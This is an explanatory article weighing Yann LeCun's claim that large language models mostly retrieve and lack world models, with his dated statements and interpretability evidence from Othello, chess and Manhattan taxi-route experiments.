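# Yann LeCun's claim that large language models only retrieve and have no model of the world: the evidence for and against

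## What LeCun claims and how it can be tested

Yann LeCun is a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning. He was chief AI scientist at Meta until the end of 2025, when he left to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. LeCun argues that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, mostly retrieve knowledge that people have already written down, and that they have no model of the world to predict the results of an action. If he is right, bigger LLMs will not reach human-level intelligence, and researchers will need to build a different kind of system.

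In a lecture described in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), LeCun said that the industry had invested hundreds of billions in the expectation that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence, and called that expectation "complete BS". AMI Labs had recently raised over $1 billion to pursue the alternative, so both sides have a financial stake in the answer.

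LeCun's argument combines three claims, any of which could be true while the others are false. The *retrieval claim* is that an LLM answers by recalling stored text or facts, with at most small changes. The *world-model claim* is that an LLM contains nothing that tracks the state of the world and how it changes. The *planning claim* is that an LLM cannot choose actions by predicting their results. A pocket calculator, for example, does more than retrieve, because it works out sums that nobody has ever written down, yet it has no model of the world and plans nothing. Similarly, a network could keep track of every piece in a game of draughts but never use that record to look ahead.

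### How developers make an LLM

An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers (its parameters). Developers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the network to predict each token from the ones before it. For the text "The lift went up one floor, from floor 2 to floor", a well-trained network puts most of its probability on "3". Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the penalty

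$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token that actually comes at position $t$. The penalty for a token is zero if the network gave it probability 1, and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. On the Big Technology Podcast in March 2025, LeCun put the amount of training text at $10^{13}$ to $10^{14}$ tokens, roughly the whole public internet. To write an answer, the network picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats.

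This penalty does not refer to lifts or explicitly require a model of them. Much of the dispute depends on whether such a model forms anyway because it helps to reduce the penalty, which is an empirical question.

*Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation published in the journal *Dædalus*, describes the usual methods for the training that comes next. Experts write good answers for the network to imitate. The network also produces many outputs, people rate them, and the training makes the well-rated ones more probable. If the output is a program or a mathematical proof, a computer can run or check it, so no human rater is needed. This last method weakens one quick argument for the retrieval claim, that a system trained to reproduce text can only reproduce text, because this training rewards any correct proof, including one that nobody has written before.

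A reasoning model is an LLM trained by reinforcement learning to write out intermediate steps before it answers. It still produces one token at a time, but it can use thousands of tokens to try a case, find an error and start again. It therefore does far more computation per question and can refer back to its earlier steps. In the same podcast, LeCun granted that writing out steps works "to some extent" but denied that it amounts to real reasoning.

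### What LeCun has said, and when

LeCun's wording has changed enough that the date of a quotation matters. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he listed four marks of intelligent behaviour: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. He said LLMs had none of them or had them only "in a very primitive way".

A year later, LeCun put more weight on retrieval. In the Big Technology Podcast episode *Why Can't AI Make Its Own Discoveries* (2025), the host, Alex Kantrowitz, asked why systems that had memorised nearly all human knowledge had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. LeCun replied that we should expect discoveries from AI in general, but not from LLMs. He said people might come to feel that they had someone with a PhD sitting next to them, but they would actually have a system with "gigantic memory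 and retrieval ability", not one "that can invent solutions to new problems". He specified that he meant LLMs "in their purest form", but made no exception for any subject.

At the India AI Impact Summit on 19 February 2026, LeCun said that LLMs, "to some extent, except for a few domains, are mostly information retrieval systems", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026). The phrase "advanced information retrieval systems", since attributed to him, is a reporter's paraphrase from MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026). French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun Pushes Back on AGI Hype at India AI Summit* (2026) quoted the end of his sentence without the qualifications at its start. Those qualifications matter for any test, because a single counterexample can't refute a claim about what LLMs "mostly" do.

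At the summit LeCun also named exceptions, saying that the systems give the impression of going beyond retrieval in generating code and "maybe doing some type of mathematics". He then said that mental models let people and animals predict the consequences of their actions, and added, "And LLMs don't do this, really."

LeCun gives his fullest account in the *Dædalus* conversation, where he describes three limitations of LLMs. First, exact prediction fails on physical data, which is noisy and only partly observed. Second, LLMs lack a world model, which he defines as "state, action, next state". Third, training on expert answers covers the common questions but leaves an endless tail of uncommon ones, so a system that seemed brilliant suddenly fails on a basic notion because nobody trained it on that version of the question. The third limitation gives a testable prediction that small changes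 to a familiar question should make an LLM fail.

Through the rest of 2026, his statements grew blunter on planning and more generous on mathematics. At Brown in April, he said that "almost none" of the current AI agents, systems that take actions on a user's behalf, could predict the outcome of what they do. In a May interview reported in Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, he said that LLMs are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions. He entirely exempted coding and mathematics because, he said, reasoning in those fields consists of manipulating symbols. Gamble's article identifies AMI Labs as a portfolio company of Zetta, an investor. In July, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he called LLMs "completely useless, essentially" for real signals such as video and industrial sensor data.

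Three reports describe what LeCun said at a press event in Seoul on 12 October 2026. According to 박 (2026), in the Korean report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he said that current AI replays knowledge humanity has accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. Jo (2026), in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*, writes that he accepts AI can prove theorems but denies that LLMs reliably understand physical cause and effect. Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, quotes him as saying that any system acting "in the real world or the digital world" must be able to predict the consequences of its own actions. In late November, 杨 (2026), in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, reported on another clip, in which he compares the text an LLM trains on with what a small child has seen.

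LeCun has widened the exemptions to his claim over time. In March 2025 he made none. By February 2026 he exempted code and "maybe" some mathematics, and by May he exempted both without the "maybe". It is reasonable to change a view as results come in. However, a new theorem from a language model would refute only what he said in 2025, so evidence against his present retrieval claim has to come largely from outside code and mathematics.

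LeCun's claim about planning has varied in strength without a clear trend, from "don't do this, really" to "almost none" to "completely incapable" to a claim that LLMs don't plan reliably. One clear counterexample is enough to refute "completely incapable", but testing the claim about reliability requires error rates. His exemption for code is also in some tension with his Seoul remark about the digital world. An agent that repairs a large program works in code, where he grants that LLMs do more than retrieve, but it also acts in a digital world, where he says a system must predict consequences.

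### Others who share the view, and some who reject it

The best-known label for the sceptical position is "stochastic parrots", from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. They argued that a language model strings together pieces of its training text according to how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) cites that paper and LeCun's 2022 work for the view that a network superficially mimics its training data. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, calls what LLMs do "approximate retrieval". His main reason is that LLMs that could solve a standard planning puzzle did much worse when his group renamed the objects and actions without changing the puzzle's logic.

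Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, shares LeCun's doubts about how general LLMs' abilities are. When an Anthropic model and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function tied to the prime numbers, Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026). He also pointed out that Alpöge had guided the work for months, and argued that the AI could not have done it alone.

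Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, disagrees with him. He thinks predicting the next word of a difficult text really well requires understanding the text, so good prediction is evidence of understanding. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson expressed the same opposition ironically in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which applied the old label to models that had just done something mere repetition could not achieve. He then had to explain the irony to indignant readers.

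### Two meanings of "search"

LeCun compares LLMs to search engines but also says that they do no search. The two claims are compatible because he uses the word in two senses. A search engine retrieves an answer that already exists. In AI research, "search" usually means generating many candidate steps or answers, evaluating them and keeping the best.

The *Dædalus* conversation describes how this works in chess and Go. One component proposes promising moves, so that the program does not have to explore all of them. Another evaluates the positions those moves lead to, so that the program can drop the bad branches. Both are necessary because the number of possibilities grows so fast. For example, a salesman who must visit 10 cities and return home has 181,440 possible round trips, and with 20 cities there are about $6 \times 10^{16}$.

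"There's no search in a pure LLM," LeCun says there. He adds that some systems have an LLM produce many candidate answers and a separate network pick the best one, and that these are "no longer pure LLMs". So if a laboratory runs an LLM ten thousand times on one problem and a proof checker finds the one correct proof, LeCun can credit the combination. That is a fair description of the system, but it narrows his claim. A claim about pure LLMs has little bearing on a product that consists mainly of an LLM with a checker attached.

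Reasoning models are harder to classify. A reasoning model is a single network with no separate judge during use, and it writes one token after another, as LeCun says all LLMs do. But its text may include steps in which an approach is proposed, tested, rejected and replaced with another. Writing one token at a time does not show that the model considers no alternatives, since a person working on paper also writes one word at a time. We have to examine what the written steps do to tell whether they are a real search.

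LeCun also objects that searching through strings of tokens is a "very primitive" form of search. He thinks a good system would search in an abstract representation of the situation, as people do when they picture a cube turning. This idea underlies JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), the design he proposes in place of LLMs. But the objection is mainly about efficiency, and a proof found by an inefficient search can still be new.

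### Three senses of "world model"

The term "world model" is even less clear. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) notes that it has no agreed definition, and people who argue over whether LLMs have a world model often mean different things. At least three senses are in use, and a lift can illustrate all of them.

Suppose someone trains an LLM on many logs from a lift in a four-floor building. The lift starts at floor 1, and each log lists the button presses, "up" or "down", and occasionally records the floor where the doors open. Each press moves the lift one floor, except that "up" does nothing at floor 4 and "down" does nothing at floor 1. After training, the LLM writes the right floor number after a list of presses, such as 2 after "up, up, down". What might the LLM be doing internally to produce that number?

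**State representation.** In the weakest sense, a world model is an internal encoding of the current state of a situation. The network has one if its activity after "up, up, down" encodes "floor 2". Researchers look for this encoding with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from the network's activity. A probe can succeed even when the network doesn't use the information, so careful studies add an intervention. They change the activity so that the probe outputs "floor 3", then check whether the network writes 3.

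Li and colleagues give this sense an exact form. Let $W$ be the world (the building), and let a function $\alpha$ turn it into the input (the log). The first part of the network, $f_1$, turns the input into internal activity. The network contains a world model $M$, here the floor number, if there is a simple function $g$ for which

$$\varphi(w) = g(f_1(\alpha(w)))$$

for every state $w$ of the world, where $\varphi$ is the equally simple rule that takes the building to the floor number. "Simple" often means linear. Without that limit, a powerful enough $g$ could work out the floor by itself, and its success would show little about the network.

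Under this definition, a world model counts as *learned* only if no equally simple function computes $M$ directly from the input. For example, if a lift had no top or bottom floor, its position would be the starting floor plus the number of "ups" minus the number of "downs". That is a linear function of the log, so finding the position inside the network would not show that the network had learned a world model. The formula fails when the lift has end floors. If the lift starts at floor 1, the bottom floor, "down" has no effect, so "down, up" leaves it at floor 2, while "up, down" returns it to floor 1, even though the counts are the same.

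Li and colleagues look inside the network because they do not accept perfect answers as proof of a world model. They observe that a program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a table of move sequences, and it seems unhelpful to call that table a model of the game. They also leave the effects of actions to future work, so a network can fully meet their definition and still lack the kind of world model LeCun has in mind.

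LeCun uses "world model" to mean a **transition model**, a system that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. For the lift, (floor 2, "up") gives floor 3, and (floor 4, "up") gives floor 4. He wants such a model for planning. To get from floor 2 to floor 4, a system could predict that "up, down" leads back to floor 2 and that "up, up" leads to floor 4 before pressing anything. Gupta and Pruthi's working definition is similar because it includes the rules by which states change.

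The two senses may be closer than they look. A network that updates its encoding of the floor each time it reads a press is already computing transitions, at least for the presses in the log. It is still unclear whether the network can do the same for presses that nobody has made, and choose between them by their predicted results.

**Coherent model.** In the strictest sense, a model must treat two situations as the same if they are the same in the real system, and as different if they are not. "Up", "down, up" and "up, up, down" all leave the lift at floor 2, so a coherent model must give the same predictions after each of them, whatever presses come next. It must also distinguish floor 2 from floor 3.

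Suppose the network has learned a heuristic, a rule that gives the right answer in many cases without following the true structure of the problem. It adds the number of "ups" to the starting floor, subtracts the number of "downs", and limits the result to the range 1 to 4. After four "ups" and a "down" this rule gives floor 4, but the lift is at floor 3, because the last "up" did nothing. In a forty-storey building, with logs that start halfway up, the lift would seldom reach either end and the rule would almost always be right. A network can therefore be very accurate and still have an incoherent model. The standard is strict, though, since a taxi driver who has a single street wrong also fails it.

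Having a world model in any of these senses may not amount to understanding. Gupta and Pruthi borrow Douglas Hofstadter's example of a computer built of dominoes that tests whether 641 is prime. Someone could track every domino without realizing that a certain one never falls because 641 is prime. But LeCun's claims are about prediction and planning, which researchers can test without agreeing on what understanding is.

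### What would count against each claim

The clearest evidence against the retrieval claim is an LLM that solves a problem whose solution, or any close variant of it, is absent from its training data. This is hard to establish because training sets are enormous and mostly secret, and contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, can make recall look like skill. Researchers therefore test models on problems that were unsolved when training ended and on altered versions of familiar problems, and they trace answers back to training documents where the data are public. A collapse in accuracy when only the names and numbers in a problem change supports LeCun's claim, while steady accuracy is evidence against it.

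A defender of the claim can always reply that the LLM retrieved the method and only filled in the particulars. This is partly right, since most new work reuses old methods. But if any reuse of a method counts as retrieval, then a mathematician who applies a known technique is also only retrieving, and the claim no longer distinguishes LLMs from people. A long chain of steps, each depending on the result of the previous one, goes beyond recall with small changes.

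Success at long tasks is only indirect evidence about LeCun's planning claim, because an agent may finish a task by acting, seeing what went wrong and fixing it, without predicting anything beforehand. Tasks in which the agent must commit to a whole plan before getting any feedback, or in which mistakes are irreversible, would provide better evidence. An even better test would be to alter the network's internal representation of an action's outcome and see whether it chooses a different action. If failures increased as plans got longer while the difficulty of each step stayed the same, that would support LeCun's claim, unless there were a simpler explanation, such as a limit on the length of the model's output.

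LeCun's favourite evidence is that no household robot is as capable as a ten-year-old and no car can learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, as a teenager can. This is only loosely related to the planning claim, since a robot may also fail because it lacks good hands, fast computation or enough recordings of movement.

The evidence needed to refute the claim that LLMs have no world model depends on what "world model" means. If it means any representation of states, it is enough to show that a probe can read the state from the LLM's activations and that intervening on them changes the output as predicted. In LeCun's sense, the LLM must predict the results of actions it has not seen carried out in a given situation. The strictest sense requires testing the LLM on many different histories that end in the same state, and an LLM can pass the weaker tests but fail this one. Board games are a convenient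 place to start because anyone can compute the true state after every move from the rules.

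## Othello: a model that learned the board from lists of moves

Othello is a board game in which two players, Black and White, take turns placing a disc on an empty square of an eight-by-eight grid. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a row, column or diagonal between the new disc and another of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour. You can easily see which squares are full from a list of moves, but you have to work through all the colour changes to know whose disc is on each square.

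Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used the game to study whether a network that only predicts the next token learns to represent the process that produces the tokens. They trained Othello-GPT, a small language model with 25 million parameters in 8 layers, on lists of moves such as "C5, E6, ...", with one token for each of the 60 squares that start empty. For each move in the list, every layer takes in 512 numbers and outputs 512 new ones. The model uses the last layer's output to compute the probabilities for the next move. They didn't give it the rules, a board or any hint that C4 is next to C5.

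The researchers trained one copy of the model on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves. They trained another on 80% of a set of about 140,000 games between human players and kept the rest for testing. Then they gave each copy the start of a game it hadn't seen and checked whether the next move it rated most probable was legal. The copy trained on synthetic games chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time, the copy trained on human games 5.17%, and an untrained network 93.29%.

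Memorization can't explain this, because there are about 25 million possible ways to play just the first ten moves, more than the number of training games. To test this directly, Li and colleagues trained a new copy of the model on 20 million games that never opened with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games. On sequences it had never seen, the model still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

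Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves grows during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. The network does usually handle passes correctly, though. A player with no legal move must pass, and the lists do not mark passes, so a network that just alternated between the players would get the turn wrong after a pass. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found that the network's top choice was legal in 99.94% of all positions and in 98.67% of those after a pass.

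### Reading the board with a probe

Legal moves alone don't reveal how the network finds them. To look for a board inside it, Li and colleagues trained a probe for each square. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes the 512 numbers $x$ from one layer and computes

$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx),$$

where $W$ is a table of adjustable weights and softmax turns the three resulting scores into probabilities that the square is black, white or empty. The researchers adjust $W$ on positions whose true board they know, then test the probe on new ones.

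The linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer. A nonlinear probe, a small neural network with one extra layer, got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer. On an untrained Othello-GPT, the same kind of probe got about 26% wrong.

A low error rate is weaker evidence than it looks because, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a nonlinear probe might compute the board itself. The result on the untrained network makes this less likely, because that network also receives the full list of moves, yet the probe could not extract the board from it.

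Much of the board is also easy to guess. Garg trained a classifier on who placed each disc and when. It labelled 80% of squares correctly without computing any colour changes. A linear probe for black, white and empty reached only 74%, so its score is not evidence that the network tracks colour changes.

### Changing one square

A probe can't show whether the network uses the board, so Li and colleagues also ran an intervention. They left the list of moves alone and edited the network's activity in the middle of its computation. They picked a square, wrote down the board $B'$ with that one disc changed, and moved the activity in small steps towards values that the probe reads as $B'$:

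$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L(p(x), B')}{\partial x}.$$

Here $L$ measures how far the probe's output is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. They repeated the edit in every later layer, because those layers also use unedited information about earlier moves. If the network uses its board to predict moves, its predictions should now be legal on $B'$, even where they are illegal in the actual game.

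For example, Black can open with C5, which traps the white disc on D5 and turns it black. The diagram shows the resulting position, with White to move. ● is a black disc, ○ a white disc and + a legal move for White. All other squares are empty.

```
     actual board            edited board

      3  4  5  6              3  4  5  6
  B   .  .  .  .          B   .  .  +  .
  C   .  +  ●  +          C   .  +  ●  .
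  D   .  ●  ●  .          D   +  ●  ○  .
  E   .  ○  ●  +          E   .  ○  ●  +
  F   .  .  .  .          F   .  .  +  .
```

On the actual board, White can play C4, C6 or E6. C6 is legal because it traps D5 between C6 and E4. If we edit the network's activity so that the probe reads D5 as white, C6 no longer traps anything and becomes illegal. But a white disc on D5 also creates three new moves: B5 traps C5, D3 traps D4, and F5 traps E5. C4 and E6 stay legal, so the network's five most probable moves should be B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5.

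No legal game reaches the edited board, because Black's first move always leaves four black discs and one white. The network therefore can't have learned the right answer from any game in its training data.

Li and colleagues scored each case by taking as many of the network's top moves as there were legal moves on the edited board, then counting the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves left out. Each wrong move therefore counts twice, because it takes the place of a legal one. In the example, a network that ignored the edit would make between two and six errors. The edit cut the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12 on 1,000 boards that can arise in play, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on 1,000 that cannot. An average of 0.12 means about six wrong moves per hundred boards.

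This is strong evidence that this one network does more than retrieve. It computes legal moves from an internal board, even for boards where it has nothing to retrieve.

### "Mine" and "yours"

The earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained to label each disc black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to label each disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%. Converting these labels to black and white requires combining them with whose turn it is. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn, and a linear function can't compute that kind of either-or.

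The new coding also passes Garg's test. A classifier that doesn't compute colour changes labels 81% of squares correctly as "mine", "yours" or empty, and the linear probe closes 92% of the gap between that score and a perfect one. A linear probe is also too simple to compute the board state on its own, which largely answers the worry about nonlinear probes.

Nanda and colleagues could then edit the board by addition. To change D5 in the example, they would add a fixed list of 512 numbers that stands for "D5 is mine" to the activity. Such edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and edits that erased a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02.

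### Chess and seven other language models

These results came from the copy trained on random games. The same methods worked poorly on the copy trained on human games, so perhaps networks form a representation of the board only when they are trained on millions of artificial games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the human set was too small. He trained two networks on 16 million human chess games, written in ordinary chess notation and given to the networks one character at a time.

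The larger network, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. It won 64% of its games against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, which plays roughly like a modest amateur. In a sample of 100 of its games, every game differed from all the training games by the tenth turn.

A chess square can be empty or hold any of twelve kinds of piece. Linear probes identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% for an untrained network. Karvonen then picked the piece that the network was about to move and erased it from the network's activity. The edit raised the share of the network's moves that were legal on a board without that piece from 41% to 92%.

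The chess network also estimates how good the players are. A linear probe could tell players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network, although the ratings never appear in the text. The estimate helps the network predict moves because strong and weak players choose different ones.

It also affects play. When games began with 20 random moves, the network won only 16.7% of them. After Karvonen added a "strong player" direction to its activity, it won 43.2%. The network likely played poorly at first because the random moves resembled those of weak players and it continued in the same style. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) reports that other chess language models are also more likely to predict weak moves when the game so far contains them. So a network trained to imitate may play worse than it is able to.

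Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the Othello training with seven language models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With the full set of synthetic games, all seven made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. Yuan and Søgaard then looked for a linear map that turns one model's activity into another's, rather than using probes, and found similarities of roughly 70% to 97%. The models might share statistics about moves and not a board, so this is arguably weaker evidence for an internal board than the earlier studies had, although Yuan and Søgaard consider it stronger.

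### A bag of heuristics

The most serious objection is that Othello-GPT probably computes its board with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules. Researchers who analyzed the network in 2024 reached this conclusion, although they could not rule out that it also uses a compact general procedure.

For example, one neuron becomes active when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and B4 and C4 already hold discs. It shifts the model's internal board towards showing B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the player who has just moved. But the neuron responds the same way whoever owned the discs on B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct the error. It also doesn't respond to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. Other neurons mostly track the move number, which is useful because edge and corner squares are rarely legal moves early in the game.

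The network chooses moves in the same piecemeal way. There are 1,036 patterns of discs along a line that make some move legal, and single neurons in three of the later layers detect about three quarters of these patterns almost perfectly.

Nanda and colleagues had already found signs of shortcuts. From about move 30, the network often works out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it completes its internal board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so it may not need the whole board. Yet editing the internal board still changed its moves in this phase, which suggests that it uses several methods at once.

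The network works out the board using heuristics, but the interventions still show that it then uses the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), which automates the search for such rules, also describes a two-step procedure in which the network works out the board and then the moves.

The network's design may also prevent it from using the obvious method, which is to replay the game and update the board after each move. Nanda and colleagues point out that this would take as many layers as there are moves, up to 60, and Othello-GPT has 8. A reasoning model can avoid this limit by writing out the board after every move.

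Even so, a patchwork of rules may fail in situations that were rare in training, just as the lift rule fails only at the top and bottom floors. Li and colleagues accept in their 2025 paper on world models that Othello-GPT combines an internal board with brittle heuristics, and they think many networks do the same.

### One small, regular world

Othello has 64 squares, exact rules and no hidden information. Success at Othello therefore does little to answer LeCun's complaint about physical data.

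The network also needs a very large number of games to learn Othello. When Yuan and Søgaard trained their models from scratch on 2,000 synthetic games, between 36% and 74% of the models' top-ranked moves were illegal. With 2 million games, 8% to 16% were still illegal. A person can learn the rules in a few minutes. This supports LeCun's view that such training is inefficient, but not the claim that it produces no model.

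In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) tested whether the result depends on having a single set of rules. They trained networks on mixtures of two games, such as ordinary Othello and a version in which trapped discs disappear from the board. The networks predicted legal moves almost perfectly in both games and largely used one internal board for both. Using a probe trained on one game, the researchers could edit the network's board for the other nearly as well as with that game's own probe. In another mixture, the second game was Othello with the names of the squares scrambled, and a single rotation of the network's internal activity turned one game's board into the other's. So the representation does not depend on particular tokens or on a single set of rules, though these are still simple games on a small grid.

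It is harder to generalize from these results to general-purpose LLMs. Yuan and Søgaard tested some well-known LLMs, but they trained all their models on Othello games first. Earlier training on ordinary text did not reliably help, and sometimes hurt. After training on the human games, GPT-2 chose illegal moves 13.6% of the time if it had first learned from text, and 5.6% if it had started from scratch. Mistral did slightly better with the text (3.3% against 4.2%). The experiment therefore shows what this type of network can learn from a million examples of one thing, but not what an LLM learns about Othello, or anything else, from the internet. Li and colleagues speculate that the most we can hope to find in general-purpose systems is *local* world models, which work only for some kinds of input.

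The Othello experiments refute the general argument that a network trained only to predict the next token can learn nothing except which tokens tend to follow which, because they provide a counterexample. Whether deployed LLMs also build representations like the Othello model's representation of the board is a separate question, and answering it requires looking inside them.

### Which kind of world model this is

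Othello-GPT clearly has a state representation, the weakest of the three senses of "world model". Linear probes can read the board from the model's activations, and editing the activations to represent a different board changes the predicted moves to match.

The evidence is only partial for a transition model, which is what LeCun means by a world model. The network updates its board as moves come in, and Nanda and colleagues found that it also represents which discs the latest move turned over. When they edited that information, the predicted moves changed to fit. But these moves have already happened, and none of the experiments shows the network working out the board that would follow from a move it has not made, then choosing a move on that basis. Its training did little to encourage this, since it rewarded predicting random legal moves, not winning. When Yuan and Søgaard had their models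 predict two moves in a row, error rates rose from under 0.1% to between 3% and 6%, even with the full synthetic dataset.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess programs, represents its best future moves internally, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on them. Leela is not a language model, because it receives the board directly and is trained to win. But it is a transformer, the same type of network as an LLM, so the claim that LLMs can't plan needs more support than the fact that they are transformers.

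Whether the system has a coherent world model, the strictest sense of the term, depends on its training data. When different orders of moves lead to the same board, the legal next moves must also be the same. According to Cao and colleagues, who summarise work by Keyon Vafa and others, the copy trained on synthetic games mostly meets this requirement, while the copy trained on human games accepts a move after one opening and rejects it after another that leads to the same board.

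## Taxi routes and planetary orbits: good predictions without a consistent map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) devised the coherence test that the version of Othello-GPT trained on human games failed. Their main experiment applied the test to taxi directions in Manhattan, where the same streets lead out of an intersection whichever way the taxi reached it.

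Vafa and colleagues used a street network with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. Each training sequence gives a start, a destination and a list of moves such as "N" or "SW", and the models receive no map or coordinates. There are three training sets. The first contains the shortest routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides from 2014. The second adds simulated traffic, which changes the best route. The third contains random walks, in which the taxi turns at random and the destination is wherever it stops.

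On start and destination pairs that were not in the training data, 96% to 99% of the models' routes were valid, and 97% of those from the first model were the shortest possible. This is some evidence against the retrieval claim, but it is weakened by the fact that the first training set covers about one in seven of all possible pairs, so a new route often shares long stretches with old ones.

### Compression and distinction on four corners

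The next turn that the models rated most probable was almost always legal, but this is a weak test. Vafa and colleagues illustrate the problem with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time.

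Their two measures therefore look at longer continuations. Take four corners joined by three two-way streets, with the street between B and D closed:

```
  A --- B
  |
  C --- D
```

**Compression** measures whether a model accepts the same continuations after two routes to the same place. Starting from A, "east, west" and "south, north" both lead back to A, where the taxi can go east or south. Suppose a model has learned from shortest routes that taxis never turn back. It fails to compress the two routes into one state, because it rejects "east" after "east, west" but accepts it after "south, north".

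**Distinction** measures whether a model allows different continuations after routes that end in different places. "East" leads to B and "south, east" leads to D. The only legal move from either corner is west, so a test of the next turn alone can't tell them apart. The difference appears one move later, because "west, south" is possible from B but not from D.

To turn this into a score, let $L(q)$ be the continuations that are legal from place $q$, and $L_M(s)$ those that the model accepts after route $s$. A model accepts a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above 1%. Compression requires

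$$L_M(s_1) = L_M(s_2)$$

whenever $s_1$ and $s_2$ lead to the same place with the same destination. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations from the model after one route and checked them after the other. A single rejection gave the pair a score of zero.

For distinction, let $S$ be the set of shortest continuations that are legal from $q_1$ and illegal from $q_2$, and $S_M$ the model's own version of that set. Then

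$$\text{recall} = \frac{|S \cap (L_M(s_1) \setminus L_M(s_2))|}{|S|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|S_M \cap (L(q_1) \setminus L(q_2))|}{|S_M|}.$$

Recall is the share of real differences that the model captures, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real. In the example, with continuations of at most two moves, $S$ contains only "west, south". A model that accepts it after both routes has a recall of 0. Another model might correctly accept "west, south" only after "east", but also accept the impossible "west, west" only after "east". Its recall is 1 and its precision is 1/2.

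### The scores, the map and the detours

The last eight rows of the table show what happened when Vafa and colleagues forced detours. At each move, with the probability shown, they replaced the model's choice with another legal move. The replacement was random or, in the harder version, the legal move the model rated least probable. A route to the destination always remained.

| | Shortest routes | With simulated traffic | Random walks |
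|---|---|---|---|
| Training routes | 2.9 million | 31 million | 91 million |
| Training tokens | 120 million | 1.7 billion | 4.7 billion |
| Parameters | 89 million | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Legal next turn | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction: precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction: recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
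| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Random detours, 1% of moves | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Random detours, 10% | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Random detours, 50% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| Random detours, 75% | 0% | 0% | 74% |
| Least probable move, 1% | 66% | 64% | 100% |
| Least probable move, 10% | 6% | 4% | 100% |
| Least probable move, 50% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| Least probable move, 75% | 0% | 0% | 51% |

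When detours replaced one move in ten, the two models trained on efficient routes failed on more than nine routes out of ten, probably because their training data included almost no taxis off an efficient route. The random-walk model stayed reliable until detours replaced most of its moves. The two copies of Othello-GPT differed similarly, with a compression score of 0.98 for the one trained on random games and 0.00 for the one trained on human games.

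So the choice of training data matters a great deal, and next-token training does not always produce an incoherent model. It is less clear which case LLMs resemble. People mostly write with a purpose, so ordinary text is more like efficient routes than random walks. But reinforcement learning also exposes a model to its own mistakes.

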